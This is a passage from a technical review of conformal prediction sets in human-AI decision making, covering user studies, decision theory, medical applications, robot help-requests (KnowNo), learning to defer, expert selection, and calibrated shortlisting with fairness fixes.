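Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with advice that included the model's scores. They pre-registered their experiment and recruited 600 people through Prolific, because an earlier comparison by Babbar and colleagues had only 15 people per group. Participants labelled photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, using a search tool to find labels. They had either no help, the model's first choice with its softmax score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set with 95% target coverage. The sets listed labels in order of the model's confidence but showed no scores.

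Each participant labelled four ordinary photographs and twelve that the researchers had heavily distorted with blur, snow or frost. The distorted images weren't exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the coverage guarantee didn't apply to them. The researchers called an image hard if the model gave the true label a probability below about 0.49, and also grouped images by the size of their conformal sets. The table shows participants' estimated accuracy (a dash means the paper gives the result only in a chart).

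| Images | Average labels in the set | No help | First choice with score | Top ten with scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

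People did better with scores than with sets on easy images, distorted or not, but better with sets on hard distorted images, largely because the alternatives were so bad. For the images in the last row, the top ten labels included the correct one only 20% of the time. The conformal sets included it 90% of the time, but people had 91 labels to look through and were no more accurate than people with no help.

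Hullman and colleagues describe such effects as small and put the advantage of prediction sets on unfamiliar images at 4 percentage points. On the hard distorted images, their advantage over the top ten labels was larger, at 9 and 21 points. The average over all the distorted images is about 4 points because the sets did worse on the easy ones.

The results on distorted images should be read with caution for two further reasons. First, each row for hard images is based on only ten photographs, and the statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between photographs. People without help were more than twice as accurate in the last row as in the row above it, so the choice of photographs clearly affects accuracy. Second, the sets contained the correct label for at least 90% of the distorted images in the experiment, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that coverage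 on such images was usually around 80%.

### Why the conclusions differ

Cresswell and colleagues conclude that conformal sets improve human decisions. Zhang and colleagues say only that sets have some advantage on hard, unfamiliar images, and that the calibration data might be better used to train the classifier. Each conclusion fits the experiments behind it, because the two groups compared sets with different alternatives.

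In the first trial, neither kind of list came with scores, so only the conformal sets gave people any information about the model's uncertainty on a particular case. In the second, the alternatives had scores, which were reliable on easy images. The sets were also much longer in the second trial. They averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels in the first, which had 10 or 20 possible labels. In the second, which had 1,000 possible labels and images chosen to include equal numbers of easy and hard ones, the sets for ordinary photographs averaged about 20. More than half of the ordinary photographs available to Zhang and colleagues would have had a set with at most one label, the size at which Cresswell and colleagues found the largest benefit.

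The first trial therefore supports a firm conclusion only about whether a list that varies in length is better than one that doesn't when neither shows scores. Neither experiment compared sets to properly calibrated probabilities on the same labels, which Zhang and colleagues suggest for future work.

### What a set leaves out

Would calibrated probabilities be better advice? In theory they should be for a decision maker who wants the best result on average. Suppose a doctor has to choose between a biopsy and a skin cream, and values the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100:

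| | Melanoma | Psoriasis |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 90 | 70 |
| Cream | 0 | 100 |

The model gives melanoma a probability of 0.08 on one photograph and 0.60 on another, and assigns the remaining probability to psoriasis. If the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.05, both photographs produce the same set. A doctor who sees calibrated probabilities would choose the cream for the first photograph, with an expected value of 92 against 71.6 for a biopsy. For the second, she would choose a biopsy, with an expected value of 82 against 40 for the cream. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common, she averages 87. If she sees only the set, she has to treat both the same way, and her best choice is to biopsy every time, for an average of 76.8.

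Even this requires her to know how often patients with this list turn out to have melanoma. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use the list without that knowledge, and these can lead to opposite decisions. A doctor who treats all the listed labels as equally likely would order a biopsy (80 against 50). One who uses the list to check her prior expectations might reason that psoriasis is 49 times as common as melanoma in her clinic, and prescribe the cream. She can't tell from the 95% coverage which is right. Hullman and colleagues conclude that nobody has defined good use of a conformal set for a decision maker who cares about the average result, but they don't regard this as a reason to avoid sets.

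The argument for probabilities assumes that they are calibrated. Calibration is hard with many labels, because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of labels. The argument also assumes that the doctor has no outside knowledge. If her patient tells her that the patch has changed quickly, 0.08 is no longer the right probability of melanoma, and a conformal set doesn't account for this new information either.

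Finally, the argument depends on people being able to use all the information they get. Some people round a high probability up to certainty, and Hullman and colleagues suggest that a list might keep them aware of the alternatives. A list can also save effort. In their account, a person with limited attention may reasonably check only a few of 1,000 labels, so a list that narrows the search is useful even if it doesn't show which of its labels is most likely.

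### Sets for cautious decision makers

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, agree that calibrated probabilities are the right advice for someone who maximises the average result. They argue that sets are the right advice for someone who is risk-averse, in the sense of wanting a result that is good enough with high probability. Such a person chooses an action $a(x)$ for each case together with a guaranteed value $\nu(x)$, and wants the guaranteed values to be as high as possible on average while satisfying

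$$P\big(u(a(X), Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $u(a, y)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the true label is $y$.

For the photograph with an 8% chance of melanoma, the cream gives the good result of 100 with a probability of only 92%, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the most it can guarantee at the 95% level is 0. A biopsy guarantees 70. The cautious doctor therefore orders a biopsy, and does the same for the photograph with a 60% chance. She can choose from the list alone, without the probabilities, by comparing the worst result of each action over melanoma and psoriasis. This is the max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst case among the listed labels.

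Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule is the best choice for someone who knows only the set and its marginal coverage, if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and the person wants to do as well as possible under the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage. They also prove that a person who knows the full distribution of the data can't do better than the max-min rule applied to a well-designed set. The second result may seem surprising, since a set discards so much, but the main step is short. Take the best possible actions and guaranteed values, and for each case let the set contain every label for which the action achieves its guaranteed value:

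$$C(x) = \{\,y : u(a(x), y) \ge \nu(x)\,\}.$$

The guarantee means that the true label is in this set with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, which is marginal coverage. The action's worst result over the set is at least $\nu(x)$, so the action chosen by the max-min rule also has a worst result of at least $\nu(x)$ over the set.

The theorem doesn't justify the sets shown in the two experiments, because those used only the model's scores. The best set also depends on the available actions and their values, and it doesn't always consist of the most probable labels. To construct it, the system has to know those values and work out the best action, which it could then simply recommend. A set might still be preferable if the doctor wants to check the reasoning or knows something that changes the choice, but the theorem doesn't cover either situation.

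The definition of risk aversion ignores how bad the results are in the remaining 5% of cases. Suppose the chance of melanoma is 4% and a missed melanoma has a value of −1,000 instead of 0. The cream gives 100 with a probability of 96%, so the rule ranks it above a biopsy, the safer choice here, however terrible a missed melanoma would be. A doctor who maximises the average would order the biopsy, with an expected value of 70.8 against 56. A smaller $\alpha$ would avoid this but make the lists longer. The 95% guarantee is also only marginal, although Kiyani and colleagues describe an extension to groups chosen in advance.

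Risk-averse calibration estimates the best sets from any model's probabilities, then adjusts a single number on held-out cases to ensure the coverage. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, it reportedly achieved a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than earlier conformal methods. These tests compared formal decision rules, so they don't show whether doctors would follow the max-min rule when shown the sets.

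### Evidence from medicine

A limited literature search found no study that showed conformal sets to practising clinicians and measured their decisions. The closest evidence on how clinicians would use them comes from interviews by Lu and colleagues in 2022, which Hullman and colleagues summarise. The clinicians' answers suggested they would use the sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify critical conditions that would mean keeping a patient in hospital. Marginal coverage doesn't make it safe to rule out a condition just because the set omits it.

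*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same images of cervical cells. The study tested three conformal methods with three neural networks. The sets reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones. An expert would spend time dismissing these and might trust the sets less. The study didn't show the sets to the experts, so it didn't test either effect.

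For treatment decisions, an ambiguous set also needs explaining. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a system that predicts whether patients with advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment. If the set contains both outcomes, the paper advises clinicians to monitor the patient more closely or measure more biomarkers, and not to read the set as a prediction that treatment will fail. The prototype also displays the probabilities, which partly answers the objection that a set gives its labels no weights.

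Most recent medical studies evaluate the sets themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that conformal prediction brought coverage in retinal disease screening close to its target, even for a model whose uncorrected sets almost never contained the true label. It warns that this doesn't establish clinical usefulness. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that inexperienced clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small because the guarantee holds for any size.

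Rare, serious conditions make the shortage of data worse. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) links prediction sets to clinical actions and tests whether there is enough evidence to certify a low rate of severe errors. It could certify an overall limit of 5% on its COVID-19 images and on a collection of skin images, but it couldn't certify 1% in any of its three settings, because even zero errors on the available severe cases would have been too little evidence. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ severe cases is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 299. For an error rate of 5%, 59 cases are enough. Testing several claims at once, as the paper does, raises these numbers.

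Evidence on other forms of AI advice suggests that professionals may not benefit automatically. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but its help did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to radiologists giving the model's output too little weight. The help was most useful when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, and harmful when the model was uncertain. If radiologists responded to prediction sets in the same way, short sets would help and long ones could make their decisions worse.

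## Combining prediction sets with deferral

A system can act on a prediction set that contains one label and ask a person to choose when the set contains several. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a large language model plans the robot's actions and conformal prediction determines when the robot asks for help.

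### One ambiguous instruction

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles the instruction as follows:

1. The language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and some examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E for an action that isn't listed.
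2. The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores.
3. The system keeps every option that scores above a cut-off, which comes from split conformal prediction on scenarios with known right answers.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.48, the metal bowl scores 0.40, every other option scores at most 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.30. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl and that option had scored 0.92, the robot would have acted without asking.

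The multiple-choice format avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces, so long sentences tend to score lower whether or not they make sense.

Ren and colleagues assume that the person picks the right option if the set contains it and stops the robot otherwise. The plan then fails only when the set omits the right option, so 85% coverage means at least 85% success. They also want this guarantee to hold for the particular calibration set in use. With 400 calibration scenarios, aiming for about 89% coverage gives 99% confidence that the true coverage is at least 85%.

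The guarantee counts all failures equally. If the set contains several options and all of them are wrong, the person can stop the robot. But if it contains only the metal bowl, the robot puts that bowl in the microwave without asking.

### From one step to a whole task

Most tasks take several steps, and errors add up. If each step's set omits the right action 5% of the time, a three-step task can fail up to 15% of the time. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because what the robot does first changes what it sees next.

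KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. Each calibration example is a sequence of steps in which the robot has taken the right action every time. Its score is the lowest probability that the language model gave to a right action at any step:

$$f(\text{task}) = \min_t f(x_t)_{y_t}.$$

Each calibration task is scored by the lowest probability given to any of its right actions, so a three-step task with probabilities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60 scores 0.35. Conformal prediction uses these scores to set a cut-off that a new task's score will reach with the chosen probability. If the lowest probability reaches the cut-off, all the others do too. The robot can therefore apply the same cut-off at each step without seeing the later ones, and with the chosen probability every set in the task will contain the right action. As long as the person chooses the right action at each step, the robot follows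 the same kind of path as the calibration examples.

Sometimes more than one action is acceptable, for example if the person wants a soda and there are two kinds on the table. Ren and colleagues extend the method to guarantee that the set contains at least one acceptable action.

### How often the robots succeeded and asked

In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closer overall to its 85% target than the alternatives. These included asking the language model to write out a prediction set, or to state whether it was certain. Neither lets the user control the error rate.

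The tests on real robots compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the highest, until they reach a chosen total. The researchers set that total so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, so the main difference between them was how much human help they used.

| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average options in the set | Steps with a request for help |
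|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

KnowNo reduced the share of steps that needed help by 14 percentage points on both tasks. The robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. In the kitchen, it completed only 76% of the tasks despite the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of action but not whether the robot carries it out successfully.

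The researchers also assumed in their experiments that people always help correctly. For the food-sorting task, they simulated a person who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes donuts. If a real person answered a tenth of the requests wrongly, the kitchen robot's rate of correct plans could fall by almost 7 percentage points.

These results are from 2023, and most of them used Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still produced 87% correct plans but requested help in 86% of trials. A weaker model therefore leads to more requests for help, provided that the calibration is done with that same model. A newer model should need less help with clear instructions, but "move a few blocks" is ambiguous for any model because it doesn't specify how many.

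Later work on language models relaxes some of these assumptions. Saketos and colleagues' 2026 queueing method accounts for waiting time, which KnowNo ignores. The guarantees of Noorani and colleagues' multi-round method, also from 2026, hold even when people's help is wrong. Both methods concern answers to questions, not a robot's actions. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) tests trained deferral on questions whose answers are passages in a text. It lists as ongoing work a version that could switch between models partway through an answer.

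### Set size says nothing about the expert

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar trigger to classification. The rejector abstains unless the prediction set has exactly one label. Overall coverage of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of these single labels are right. If 60 of 100 sets have one label, and the five sets that omit the true label are all among those 60, the model is wrong on about 8% of the cases it answers.

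A larger problem arises when the system passes the remaining cases to an expert, because a long set shows that the model is uncertain but not that the expert would do better. This matters little when the system asks a person which bowl she meant, because she knows. It matters more for the doctor in the earlier example, who always recognises melanoma but can't tell psoriasis from eczema. If the set contains psoriasis and eczema, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, deferring lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis from 0.6 to 0.5. If it contains melanoma and psoriasis with the same probabilities, deferring raises the chance from 0.6 to 1. A rule based on set size treats these cases the same way, because both sets have two labels.

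In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) raise this objection to deferring the cases with the largest sets. They add that deferring them after calibration breaks the coverage guarantee for the remaining cases.

### Deferring some cases and giving sets for the rest

Their own method, D-CP, makes the deferral decision first. It trains a classifier and a rejector together with a version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which takes the expert's accuracy into account. It then removes from the calibration set every case that the rejector would defer, and computes the conformal threshold from the rest. The expert decides every new case, with a prediction set if the rejector keeps the case and without any advice if it defers. Because the rejector applies the same rule to calibration cases and new cases, the ones it keeps are still exchangeable, and the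 coverage guarantee holds for them. Removing the deferred cases shrinks the calibration set, so if 20% of cases are deferred, a designer needs 25% more calibration data for the same precision.

The prediction sets shrink if the rejector removes cases where the model gave the true label a low probability. In the opening example, with nine calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.2$, a label needed a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. If the rejector defers the two cases with the highest scores, seven remain, the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.45. The ambiguous photograph's set then shrinks from melanoma and psoriasis to melanoma alone.

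Babbar and colleagues try to prove that this happens whenever the model's average loss is lower on the cases it keeps than on all cases. But the proof wrongly infers that the cut-off must rise when the average probability for the true label rises. The cut-off depends on the lowest of these probabilities, not on their average. Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives the true one a probability of 0.9 in nine calibration cases, 0.6 in ten and 0.1 in one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.6. If the rejector defers the ten cases at 0.6, the average probability rises from 0.71 to 0.82, but the cut-off falls to 0.1, so every set contains both labels.

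In the experiments on CIFAR-100, deferring 20% of the images reduced the average set size from 3.3–4.6 labels to 2.1–2.9, depending on the conformal method. Part of this drop occurs because the hard images are deferred, which leaves easier ones in the average. The system's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 72.3% with a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time.

### The human study and its images

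Babbar and colleagues also tested D-CP on 60 people recruited through Prolific. Half saw ordinary conformal sets for 15 CIFAR-100 images. The other half saw D-CP's shorter sets for 12 of the images and no set for the remaining three, which D-CP had deferred.

| | D-CP | Ordinary conformal sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 15 images | 76% | 67% | 0.002 |
| Accuracy, 12 images with a set in both groups | 88% | 81% | 0.058 |
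| Rated usefulness (out of 10) | 7.9 | 6.3 | below 0.001 |
| Rated trust in the model (out of 10) | 8.0 | 6.9 | 0.006 |

The choice of images favoured D-CP. The researchers drew the 12 images at random, but only from those where D-CP's set was shorter and both sets contained the right label, so a shorter set could never do harm by omitting it. For the three deferred images, they chose ones where the ordinary set contained only wrong labels. People who saw those sets picked a wrong label from them 93% of the time. The study gives some evidence that shorter sets help when they still contain the right label, and that showing no set is better than showing one with only wrong labels. It doesn't measure how much D-CP would help on a typical mix of images.

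The results on the deferred images also show how much deferral depends on knowing the expert. The accuracies in the table imply that people without a prediction set got only about 30% of these images right. Training for CIFAR-100 used a simulated expert, so the rejector had learned nothing about these participants' strengths.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for accuracy here. In an earlier study with 30 people, Babbar and colleagues found that participants shown conformal sets reported much higher trust than those shown the model's first choice (8.0 versus 5.9), but accuracy was 76% in both groups.

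### A set for the deferral decision

D-CP relies on its rejector, which can also be wrong. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the rejector itself. In one form of the method, the two possible labels are "defer" and "do not defer". Suppose the rejector gives them scores of 0.55 and 0.45. An ordinary rejector would defer, but with a conformal cut-off of 0.40, both labels stay in the set, so it is unclear whether the model or the expert should answer.

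In an earlier workshop version, Fang and Nalisnick tested two responses to unclear cases on CIFAR-10, abstention and consensus prediction, and reported improvements over the traditional method. Consensus prediction presumably means consulting both the model and the expert and relying on their agreement. In the opening example of independent errors, the model was right on 80 of 100 photographs and the doctor on 75. With only two possible labels, they would agree on 65 photographs and be right on 60 of those, or 92%. Someone else would have to decide the other 35.

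The 2026 paper reports safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. However, abstaining leaves cases undecided, and a consensus takes the expert's time even when the model could have answered alone.

A rejector can also fail when new cases differ from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that the policy switching described earlier gave better results and better calibration than existing methods on fraud detection.

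### Choosing the expert who can tell the labels apart

When several experts are available, the labels in the prediction set can help determine whom to ask. Verma and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose a group of experts after a trained system defers. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) later proposed a system without a trained rejector in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*. It accepts the model's answer if the set has one label. Otherwise, it sends the case to the expert who has been best at distinguishing the labels in the set.

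They call this ability segregativity. The system measures it as the share of correct answers among an expert's past cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer are in the current set. Suppose the set is cat and dog. Expert A is 95% accurate overall but got 30 of 40 such cases right, while expert B is 90% accurate overall and got 36 of 40 right. The system sends the case to B. If the set is empty, the system sends the case to the expert with the highest overall accuracy.

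The measure excludes answers outside the set. If B had also called 20 other cats "deer", B's score would still be 90%. This is harmless if experts must choose from the set, but the tests used labels that people gave without seeing any set.

Those labels came from CIFAR10H. The table shows results for one of the three networks, with 9,000 test images per run.

| Who answers | Accuracy | Images sent to people | Average images per person consulted |
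|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.4% | 0 | – |
| Most accurate person available, every image | 99.0% | 9,000 | 49.0 |
| Model, or a random person if the set isn't a single label | 96.9% | 2,364 | 1.5 |
| Model, or the most accurate person | 99.0% | 5,991 | 35.9 |
| Model, or the person best at separating the labels | 99.6% | 5,645 | 4.3 |

Bary and colleagues report that their method cuts the workload by a factor of up to 11. This refers to the number of images per person consulted, which fell from 49.0 to 4.3. The total number of images sent to people fell by only 37%. Most of the reduction per person comes from spreading the work over roughly 1,300 people instead of 180, which few organisations could do.

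The accuracy figures are also optimistic. For each method that uses sets, the researchers report the result at the $\alpha$ that gave the highest accuracy. They also estimated each person's skills from all of that person's other answers, about 20 per category. With around 15 per category, or 150 answers per person, the method was less accurate than the most accurate person. An organisation can add an expert without retraining anything, but it needs a good record of that expert's past answers. However, the method's advantage over the most accurate person grew from 0.4 to 3.0 points when only the least accurate quarter of the people remained.

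A second test used ImageNet-16H, but people had labelled distorted photographs while the networks saw undistorted ones. The networks were at least 97.5% accurate and people averaged 86%, so the method consulted people on at most 12 of 200 images. It improved on the model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

The method also assumes that a person classifies all images of the same category equally well. Some trained multi-expert systems can learn from other features, such as the dialect of a post in hate speech detection.

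### Choosing a group for each case

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* describes a method that selects several experts for each case instead of one. Every expert first answers alone. The system ignores answers outside the prediction set and uses the remaining answers, along with the experts' confusion matrices, to pick a provisional label. It keeps the experts whose answers fit that label. These experts then choose again, but only from the prediction set, and the majority choice becomes the final decision.

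Suppose the prediction set contains cat and dog. Two experts answer cat, a third answers dog and a fourth answers deer. The system drops the fourth expert, whose answer is outside the set. It then scores each label by multiplying the remaining experts' odds of answering as they did if that label were true, counting only odds above 1. If the truth were cat, the first two experts would have had chances of 0.9 and 0.8 of answering cat, or odds of 9 and 4, so cat scores 36. If the truth were dog, the third expert would have had a 0.95 chance of answering dog, or odds of 19, and the first two would have had odds below 1, so dog scores 19. Cat has the higher score, so the first two experts make the final choice.

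On CIFAR-10H images, accuracy with five experts was 98.1% to 98.5% across three classifiers. The classifiers alone were 92.7% to 96.3% accurate, and a single expert was about 95.2% accurate. Straitouri and colleagues' 2022 system, in which one expert chooses from a prediction set, reached 96.6% to 97.7%.

In these tests, real people gave the first answers, but the final choices from the sets were simulated with the choice model that Straitouri and colleagues used in 2022. The method also assumes that experts err independently, but a blurred image of a cat that looks like a dog may mislead most of the group, and a majority vote then offers little protection. Every expert has to answer before the system selects a group, so the method can improve accuracy but doesn't save the experts any time.

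## Shortlisting candidates for human review

The earlier methods determine who answers each case and with what help. In screening, a model searches a large pool of people, and human reviewers examine only those it shortlists. A hospital might search its records this way for patients who qualify for a medical trial, and an employer might sort job applications. A shortlist contains several people for one label, "qualified", and any number of them may fit it, whereas a prediction set contains several labels for one case, only one of which is right.

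*Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) presents Calibrated Subset Selection (CSS), a method that aims to find the smallest shortlist containing at least $k$ qualified candidates on average. CSS works with any classifier that gives each candidate a score.

### Why calibrated scores aren't enough

The task would be easy if each score were the candidate's true probability of being qualified, given the model's inputs. The hospital could go down the ranking and stop when the probabilities add up to at least $k$. For $k = 2$, three patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 would be enough.

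A calibrated classifier doesn't have to give these probabilities, because it can give the same score to patients with different chances of qualifying. Suppose type A patients always qualify, type B patients qualify 20% of the time, and three in eight patients are type A. Half of all patients then qualify, so a classifier that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. To find two qualified patients in a pool of ten, it shortlists four at random. If all ten are type A, two would have been enough. If all ten are type B, the four include only 0.8 qualified patients on average, and the hospital would have to examine all ten to expect two.

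The classifier's scores don't distinguish these two pools, so any rule based on them shortlists the same number from both on average. For one of the pools, that number is at least four away from the right one. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the error can be at least $(m-k)/2$ people for a pool of $m$. They also cite proofs that the true individual probabilities can't be learned from data without assumptions about the distribution. They therefore aim for a guarantee that holds on average over pools, similar to marginal coverage in conformal prediction. The four patients in the example meet that standard because they include two qualified patients on average over random pools.

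### Choosing the threshold

CSS needs a calibration set of $n$ candidates whose qualifications are known. For each threshold $t$, it computes the share of these candidates who are qualified and also score at least $t$:

$$\hat\delta_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \ge t]\; y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if candidate $i$ is qualified and 0 otherwise. A pool of $m$ people should then yield about $m\hat\delta_t$ qualified people above the threshold. CSS picks the highest threshold that satisfies

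$$\hat\delta_t \ge \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The square root is a margin for sampling error, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails because the calibration set was unrepresentative. CSS tries every threshold on the same data, so the margin must hold for all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality provides such a margin.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 candidates, 50 of them qualified, and the hospital wants three qualified patients from each pool of 100. Without the margin, $\hat\delta_t$ must be at least 0.03, so the threshold must keep 30 of the 50 qualified candidates. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the margin is 0.039, which raises the requirement to 69 qualified candidates. No threshold can meet it because the calibration set has only 50, even though a pool of 100 contains five qualified patients on average.

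| Calibration candidates | Qualified among them | Margin | Qualified candidates the threshold must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.039 | 69 (impossible) |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.012 | 423 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.004 | 3,388 |

The target becomes feasible at about 3,750 calibration candidates. It takes this many because the margin stays the same size no matter how rare qualified candidates are. If the hospital had fixed one threshold in advance, an estimate of 3% from 1,000 candidates would have a standard error of only about half a percentage point.

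### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of calibration set, CSS shortlists contain at least $k$ qualified people on average. Like the coverage guarantee for prediction sets, this holds for any classifier, as long as new candidates come from the same population as the calibration set.

A single shortlist can still contain fewer qualified people than the target. If shortlists from pools of 100 contain exactly three qualified people on average, about 42% of them contain fewer than three and 5% contain none. Wang and colleagues also derive a bound for single pools, but it is useful only for larger targets. If both of the bound's error allowances are set to 10% and the target is 50, a shortlist has at least an 80% chance of containing at least 34 qualified people. With a target of five, the bound is below zero.

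CSS produces shortlists of near-optimal size if candidates with higher scores are at least as likely to be qualified as those with lower scores. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, it then shortlists on average at most $m/n + m\sqrt{2\ln(2/\alpha)/n}$ more qualified people than the best possible threshold for the same classifier. For a pool of $m = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$ calibration candidates, that is about 2.5 people. The hospital's pools contain only two more qualified patients than the target, so the bound is uninformative there. With a million calibration candidates, it falls to about 0.25.

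The experiments used US Census records, with employment as a proxy for qualification. Wang and colleagues adjusted the data so that about 20% of people counted as qualified, and asked for five qualified people from each pool of 100. Three methods without a formal guarantee, including two that recalibrated the scores in standard ways, did not reliably shortlist enough qualified people. CSS shortlisted enough in more than the required 90% of runs. It also gave shorter lists than an alternative that sorts scores into bins and has a similar guarantee, except when the scores were pure noise. Both methods made up for less accurate scores or less calibration data by producing longer lists.

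### A target for each group

If the classifier is less accurate for a minority group, that group's qualified members tend to get lower scores, and a single threshold leaves more of them out. When Wang and colleagues added noise only to the minority group's scores, ordinary CSS shortlisted fewer and fewer of its members.

A second version, CSS (Diversity), applies the method to each group separately, with its own target, calibration data and threshold. It is inspired by the Rooney rule, which requires employers to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group for each position. To keep the overall chance of failure at $\alpha$, the method divides $\alpha$ equally among the groups. Each group's shortlist then contains, on average, the group's target number of qualified people.

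Suppose pools contain 80 majority and 20 minority candidates on average, 20% of each group is qualified, and the targets are four qualified majority candidates and one qualified minority candidate. Before the margin is added, each threshold must keep 25% of the group's qualified members. If the calibration set has 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority candidates and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the margins raise this share to 33% for the majority and 40% for the minority. The group with less data gets a more generous threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden of uncertainty from minority candidates to the employer, who can shorten the list by collecting more data on minority candidates or building a better classifier. In the noise experiment, CSS (Diversity) kept enough qualified people from both groups.

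### Unfair rankings within a group

A shortlist can include enough qualified people from a group and still leave out the group's most promising members. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a calibrated classifier can reject members of a group who are more likely to be qualified than those it shortlists. The table gives an example with three equally common scores and two groups, each making up half of the people with each score.

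| Score | Qualified in group A | Qualified in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |

Every score equals the average of its row, so the classifier is calibrated. If an employer shortlists everyone who scores 0.5, the list includes members of group B with a 20% chance of being qualified and leaves out others in that group with a 60% chance. Separate thresholds can't correct this because they don't change the ranking within group B.

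Okati and colleagues propose merging neighbouring scores until, in every group, people with a higher score are at least as likely to be qualified as people with a lower one, a property they call within-group monotonicity. Here, merging 0.4 and 0.5 into a single score of 0.45 is enough. At that score, 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, compared with 40% and 20% at 0.3. The employer can no longer prefer the less promising members of group B, but also can't distinguish people who originally scored 0.4 from those who scored 0.5.

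Merging more scores than necessary makes shortlists longer, so the aim is to keep as many separate scores as possible. Fixing violations one at a time from the bottom can merge too many scores. In the example, this would first merge 0.3 and 0.4 because of group A, then find a new violation in group B, and end with a single score for everyone. Finding the best merger among all possible mergers is NP-hard. If only neighbouring scores may merge, dynamic programming finds the best solution in time proportional to the cube of the number of scores. It builds the solution from the lowest scores upward and stores the best merger for each range.

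Requiring a score of 0.4 to mean a 40% chance in every group is stricter and would also rule out this unfairness, but merging often can't meet that requirement. If a classifier underrates one group at every score and the groups are equally represented at each score, that group is still underrated after merging.

Okati and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of Census data. With 15 score levels, more than 30% of non-citizens had a score at which this unfairness could affect them, while people born in the US were almost never at risk. Across the whole population, the share at risk was below 5% with ten levels or fewer and above 12% with 40. More detailed scores help keep shortlists short, but they increased the risk. Repairing the scores made the shortlists only slightly longer.

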